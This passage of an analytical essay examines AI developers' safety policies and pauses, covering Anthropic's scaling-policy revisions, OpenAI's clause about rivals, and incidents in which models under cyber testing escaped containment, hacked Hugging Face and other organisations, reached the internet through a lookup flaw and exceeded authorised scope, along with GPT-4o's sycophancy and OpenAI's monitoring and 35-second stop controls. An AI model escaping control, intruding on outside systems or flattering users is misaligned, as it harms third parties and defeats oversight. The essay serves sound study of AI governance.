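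If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. This resembles the conditional commitment discussed earlier, but a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its commitment. If each of four competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41 percent.

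Neither promise applies when several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which is when race incentives are strongest. Karnofsky sees the appendix as a statement of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and expects it to do little good or harm. He argues that companies know too little about one another's safeguards to promise much based on them.

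Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Amodei went further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed it could not build AI safely. Both statements leave the decision to the company's judgment at the time, so neither is a binding release rule.

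Other revisions changed who checks that judgment. Since late April, the Long Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But the July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

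The most important revisions may be those to the threshold for automated research, since it determines when the promises in the appendix apply. In April, Anthropic decided that a model could cross it by doubling the rate of AI progress that people would achieve without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose progress ran at 10 units a year before AI contributed much, and would now be 5 without AI's help but is 10 with it. That could have counted under the April wording because it is double the rate without AI, but it does not count under July's, which requires 20.

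Anthropic's reason is that steady progress need not lead to the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But METR later found that the pace of the company's capability gains had nearly doubled within a year, so small differences in the threshold's wording could soon determine whether a model has crossed it.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

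Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 is a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

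In its announcement, Anthropic described three further difficulties. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, which gave it a weak case for asking others to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a security standard from the research institute RAND, designed to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considers the standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

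Together, these difficulties make a pause much less attractive than the four-week wait in the Thursday launch. The pause could last for years, and Anthropic would have little evidence to persuade rivals or governments to join it. Leaders who estimated the risk perfectly could still see these difficulties as a good reason not to bind themselves.

However, none of this answers the argument from degraded judgment. Anthropic did not claim that its leaders had become better at judging risk under pressure. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance. But a company worried about careless rivals could drop its pause commitment and still bind itself in other ways, such as by delaying amendments for six weeks. Under version 3.0, the board can approve a change after consulting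 the Trust, and Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect.

### Karnofsky's view of the race

Karnofsky defends the same policy, but he sees the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. He began pressing for it in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. He does not think today's models pose a high catastrophic risk, or that the company had only just realized how unlikely strong regulation was.

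His biggest concern about the old policy is that it based its requirements on what would make the risk low, regardless of whether anyone could meet them. He thinks a demanding but achievable target motivates people better, just as a runner trying to beat a personal record will probably finish faster than one trying to beat the world record. When staff began preparing for the next level of safeguards, he saw them choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not meet the requirement. He also believes the requirements put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

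Karnofsky also disagrees with Anthropic's official description of the race as a collective action problem. He does not think it is mainly a coordination problem, and he denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that pausing without convincing evidence of danger would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company that is winning is in a better position to propose a truce.

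If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic faces the determined rival described earlier, which would not hold back in response to a pause or a conditional promise. But he does not name the companies he means or give evidence about their intentions, so outsiders have to take his description of the race largely on trust. He also acknowledges that the situation could change.

### What critics say

The critics who feel most betrayed had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but thinks the reversal will make it harder for people to trust Anthropic and for labs and governments to coordinate. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if even Anthropic cannot.

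The earlier games support him on this point, because a rival that has seen Anthropic withdraw one promise has reason to doubt the next. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and that people should judge each change on its merits. He says he would have argued for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known people would treat it as fixed. That may be fair to the drafters, but a promise can influence a rival only if the rival expects the company to keep it even when doing so hurts the company.

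Other critics attribute the removal to financial interest, and Anthropic's conduct since then has not satisfied them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company announced on November 30, 2026, that it had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay and no published rule had required it, so removing the commitment did not stop Anthropic from waiting.

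But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog techtrenches.dev, points out that outsiders cannot check the original date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock listing prospectus, and it kept shipping its current products. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

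Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, are more sympathetic. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but came to a more positive view after considering the alternatives. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the commitment and paused. Keeping the commitment but using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop a promise the company would not keep, and had never much expected Anthropic to pause.

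They worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

Writing in early 2026, Williams and Freund mainly objected that Anthropic should be pressing much harder for strong regulation if, as it argues, one company cannot solve the problem alone and existing laws are too weak. Karnofsky's view of the race strengthens this argument, because companies that only needed to coordinate might reach an agreement by themselves, but a determined rival would not join one. The laws that Amodei proposed in June and November answer much of the objection, though a company's lobbying can differ from what its chief executive proposes in essays.

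### How far the case moves the balance

The change to version 3.0 fits the predictions of the race-incentives explanation fairly well. Anthropic made the change openly, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its rule, and cited its rivals' conduct as a main reason. It also recommended equal limits for all developers. Karnofsky doesn't regret the change and wishes it had come sooner. The process took about a year, so Anthropic didn't improvise the change in the week of a launch.

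Motivated reasoning could have produced much the same record. People who wanted to escape an expensive rule would also point to reckless rivals, uncertain evidence and slow governments, and would sincerely find these reasons convincing. They would also feel as little regret as Karnofsky. A year of discussion does not rule this out, because commercial pressure can last that long. Some of the evidence that thresholds are ambiguous arrived after Karnofsky had begun pressing for the change, though a good argument can gain support later.

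A company's leaders might misjudge their rivals rather than the danger of their models. In the earlier example, a rule was worth adopting if the rival had more than a one-third chance of matching it. If the true chance is 40 percent but the leaders have convinced themselves it is 20 percent, they will drop a useful rule even though their estimate of the catastrophic risk is accurate.

Outsiders cannot test this because they have not seen the leaders' private estimates of the risk or of their rivals' responses. According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic adopted version 3.0, it had completed only a partial trial of outside review, covering one of its four kinds of risk.

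The 2025 security amendment suggests degraded judgment more than race incentives. Anthropic made it just before its own launch, did not mention rivals, and redefined what the standard required. But its leaders might also have made the change because they knowingly put the launch first, or because they noticed that the standard was badly written only when they had to apply it.

The calculation should include that last possibility separately, since Karnofsky's account implies that Anthropic would have had reason to replace its old rules even without race incentives or degraded judgment. Suppose an investigator gives four explanations a starting probability of 25 percent each. She thinks an early, open change that cites rivals is twice as likely if there were race incentives, and the security amendment is twice as likely if judgment was degraded or the rules were badly designed.

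| Explanation | Starting probability | Open change citing rivals | Security amendment before launch | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race incentives alone | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Degraded judgment alone | 25% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Both | 25% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Badly designed rules | 25% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 20% |

Her probability that race incentives played a part rises from 50 to 60 percent, as does her probability that degraded judgment did. If she accepts the technical reasons for the security amendment and leaves it out, the figure for race incentives rises to 67 percent and the one for degraded judgment stays at 50. Her inputs are guesses, but even with these fairly generous ones, her estimates change only a little. The case is also about why a company rewrote its rules, and people may relax a rule in advance for different reasons than they release a particular model they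 should hold back.

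## What do other release decisions and pauses show?

Decisions about particular models are closer to the Thursday launch than Anthropic's revision, which concerned a rule. Since April 2025 the public has learned of several such decisions, including a release that OpenAI withdrew, pauses in training at two companies, and a finished model that OpenAI withheld.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. But some of the expert testers who talk to a model before launch felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh the favorable results against these testers' concerns. It released the update, which flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive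 decisions. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it.

In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that going ahead with the release because users liked the model had been the wrong decision. It attributed the model's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' approval therefore helped cause the sycophancy and then served as evidence for the release. A trial that measures whether people like a model will tend to favor one that flatters them.

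OpenAI does not mention competitors or a deadline in the post-mortem. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier and Meta had released Llama 4 in early April, but rivals launched new models so often in 2025 that the timing is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Competition may still have influenced the decision indirectly. A company whose users can easily switch chatbots has good reason to value their approval, and may therefore give too little weight to a warning about a popular update.

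The case looks more like misjudgment than a knowing gamble, since OpenAI reversed the release within days and called it a mistake. But the mistake was easy to admit, because ChatGPT's users had already seen the fault and the company lost little by restoring the old version. Degraded judgment also requires that pressure caused the error. The post-mortem contains no evidence that it did, and the team might have trusted figures over impressions even without pressure.

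The remedy is similar either way. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior could in future block a launch even when the figures looked good. That shifts the burden of proof to those arguing for release, though OpenAI's own staff still decide what counts as a problem.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten days before that update, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous models. The framework still bars the release of a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Safety advisers review one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can still overrule the advisers, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

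The new version also contained an escape clause. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy six months earlier.

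OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse than the one METR proposed in 2023, because OpenAI's depends on a public event. The last condition also helps, because it requires a company to stay stricter than its least careful rival.

The condition about overall risk is weaker, because OpenAI alone judges whether it is met and compares its own contribution with a danger that already exists. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe, and five other developers relax their safeguards in response, each adding 0.4 percentage points. Each can say that it has added little, but together they have doubled the risk to 4 percent.

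OpenAI appears never to have used the clause. Using it requires a public admission, and none has come to light, so any use would have broken its terms. In May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Less than three months later, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the text dates from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined at the time. OpenAI did not mention the clause about rivals when it announced the rewrite, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause will survive.

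The clause fits the race-incentives diagnosis because OpenAI foresaw, and said openly in advance, that a careless rival might make its safeguards too great a competitive disadvantage to keep. The fact that OpenAI hasn't used the clause is much weaker evidence. Perhaps no rival has met the condition, or perhaps OpenAI would rather keep its safeguards than admit to loosening them.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

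In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

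OpenAI had not been watching the models closely enough to stop them. Its monitoring focused on models its staff used and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do. Brockman likewise wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that "we underestimated" the models' real-world cyber abilities.

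Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually resumed this work. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

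The delay grew after a separate finding on August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The evidence was preliminary, but the company applied its strictest security requirements, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until it could move them to more secure systems. A rule meant to prevent misjudgment should treat an ambiguous result this way. After Hugging Face, though, few people would have believed a finding that Astra was safely below the threshold, so OpenAI was less able than usual to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

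The hold was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on August 28 and classified Astra as Critical on September 1. Two days later it began offering the model to selected customers, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The new controls soon failed. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Infocom, relaying TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot and users' images leaked. Others involved unauthorized access to government websites.

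According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company acted on a bad result before release, when it could still have looked for reasons to discount it. The report does not state how bad the result was or whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand. A model that ignored its limits might also have been a poor product that customers had reason to avoid.

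Rivals kept launching in the same weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

OpenAI has since presented its pauses as a sacrifice. In August it wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In their November proposal for common limits, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had hurt OpenAI competitively, People Matters reports. According to Infocom, they also said OpenAI had to decide on the pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If so, OpenAI held back without any assurance that its rivals would do the same. None of the simple race games described earlier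 would predict that unless something else had changed OpenAI's payoffs.

### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI also changed how it decides whether work may continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

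OpenAI had set out different protections for three stages by November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. It tests whether models behave as intended and monitors them closely before and during use by its own staff. Once customers have access, it also guards against large-scale misuse. According to IT之家, OpenAI accepts that safety cases slow its releases, and it can now stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

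A fast switch is useful only if somebody uses it, and OpenAI's August account includes a more specific rule about when to do so. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They do not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or consider what a rival is doing, and they are expected to pause if the evidence is unclear.

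This is a small-scale binding rule, and it works because the company loses little by pausing one workload. A safety case for a whole training run is much closer to the launch decision. If staff who want the run to continue write the case, and leaders who want the same thing accept it, the case may only be a longer statement of their optimism. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new practices.

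How OpenAI organizes these reviews is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies disbanding it, but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI says that leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all report to its head of safety.

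In both accounts, senior staff within existing teams took over particular areas of risk, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. If it does not, there may be nobody below the head of safety who sees the risks together, and an assessor within a team that builds models may have more reason to want a launch. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. That would be commercial pressure, though not necessarily from a rival.

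### What OpenAI's pauses suggest

Misjudgment is the more natural explanation of the July incident, because OpenAI admitted that it put the test in the wrong risk category and left it unmonitored. The company changed the categories in August and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

However, OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring system needs roughly an additional fifth of the computing power spent on running the models it monitors. A developer in a race could knowingly have saved that computing power for its own research, and afterwards found it more comfortable to say "we underestimated the model" than "we knew and carried on". California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability",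 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counts Hugging Face among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they give OpenAI a reason to describe what happened as an honest mistake.

Even if the error was honest, nobody has shown that pressure caused it. The test that escaped was part of a safety evaluation rather than a launch, and people may underestimate a new kind of system just because it is new.

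The pauses have at least two explanations. An incident can raise a company's estimate of the risk, or raise what the company would lose from a second incident. Suppose, for illustration, that training for two more weeks is worth 20 units to the company. Either change can push the expected loss from continuing above 20 units, which would lead the company to pause.

| Situation | Estimated probability of a breach | Harm the company counts | Expected harm | Choice |
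|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgment, before the incident | 1% | 500 | 5 | Continue |
| Misjudgment, after correcting the estimate | 5% | 500 | 25 | Pause |
| Race incentives, before the incident | 5% | 200 | 10 | Continue |
| Race incentives, after a breach becomes more expensive | 5% | 500 | 25 | Pause |

In the last row, the company pauses because a second breach would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws that the first might not have brought, not because it has learned anything about its models. It may also have learned from the incident that outsiders could steal something valuable through the same gaps, which would give it a selfish reason to close them.

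The safeguards a company adds after an incident offer some evidence about which row it is in. A company that has corrected its estimate should add safeguards even where a failure would stay private, while one that fears only the consequences should concentrate on failures that outsiders would notice. Much of the monitoring that OpenAI added covers internal runs the public never sees, which is modest evidence that it corrected its estimate. But a state that is suing OpenAI may be able to obtain its internal records, so fear of the consequences could also lead the company to guard against private failures.

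September's breach complicates the first explanation because it came only a month after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation. Either the company still underestimated what its models could do, or it knew that the work was unfinished and resumed training anyway. In August it said it had "started implementing" its new requirements, which is compatible with both.

### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

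On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

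OpenAI was holding back some of its own work in the same month, so Anthropic stood to lose less ground to it by waiting. The two pauses are therefore not independent evidence of restraint. Neither company needed an agreement to pause. Both may have learned the same things from the incidents and feared another breach.

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is harder to explain in that way, because the company says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company "proactively" held itself to a higher standard, and so moved pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, from November to January.

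Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. These are upper limits, because rivals may be delaying too, and Anthropic can improve and sell its existing models while it waits.

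Anthropic diverted staff as well as delaying its model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that wanted only the appearance of a delay would have little reason to reassign senior engineers who could be improving its products. But security also protects Anthropic's own technology from theft, so some of this work would be worth doing even for a company that ignored the risk to everyone else.

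Amodei says the number of issues is representative of what AI is now finding across the industry. Anthropic may therefore have judged its security reasonably by the methods available before, and changed its mind because its tools improved. It may also have been too optimistic. Without the company's earlier estimates, the number of issues is consistent with either explanation.

This is the best evidence here that a developer can choose to wait without a new incident of its own. Race incentives did not decide the outcome, even though Amodei had written in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In November, he claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, finds the record more mixed. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and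 sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

Anthropic's incentives had also changed by November, even without a new incident. The summer's breaches had made the public and governments more alert, the company had just listed its shares, and Amodei was asking Congress to require similar restraint of everyone. A visible delay made that request more credible. A leading company can also wait more easily than one trying to catch up.

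Meta would be a useful comparison for that reason, but little is public about its delay. On September 15, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed launching a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The article does not establish how long Meta waited, what its tests found or whether the model was otherwise ready. Three days earlier, Amodei had called for developers to slow down, and Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to do so together.

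If Meta's account is accurate, its conduct fits neither diagnosis well. The company noticed a problem before launch, so its judgment worked at least that far, and it waited although rivals were moving. Meta also showed little interest in common limits, which the race-incentives diagnosis predicts only if a developer expects to win an open race. Zuckerberg may instead think that careful companies wait without being told to. He also had a reason to describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision, since that supported his case against a wider slowdown.

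### Decisions that outsiders never see

On its own, a pause that sets a company back is evidence against the claim that race incentives always prevail, but the case for binding rules doesn't depend on so strong a claim. Race incentives could decide most releases even if companies sometimes pause when they have just had a breach, hold a lead or expect a new law. The pauses also covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September total 25 days, over a quarter of a three-month lead, but it kept selling its existing models and continued some research.

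The cases are also a poor sample of release decisions. Outsiders hear about a decision mainly when a release goes wrong or the company announces that it waited. If a team applies its rule, holds a model for a month and says nothing, the public sees a March launch and doesn't know it was planned for February.

Suppose developers face 100 decisions in which they ought to wait. They wait in 80 but announce only four of those delays. They release in the other 20, and six of those releases cause visible trouble. Outsiders then know of ten decisions, six of which were releases, so they may conclude that developers usually release when they should wait. If developers instead announced half of their delays, outsiders would know of 46 decisions, 40 of them delays, even though developers would still wrongly release one time in five. In both cases, outsiders would not learn about the 14 wrong releases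 that caused no visible harm.

The delays that companies announce are also a selective sample. Amodei described Anthropic's delay in an essay proposing legislation, Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's in a proposal for common limits, and Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's while resisting a slowdown. Each company used its restraint to support the policy it already wanted. The delays may still be real, but companies have less reason to mention a delay that doesn't support an argument.
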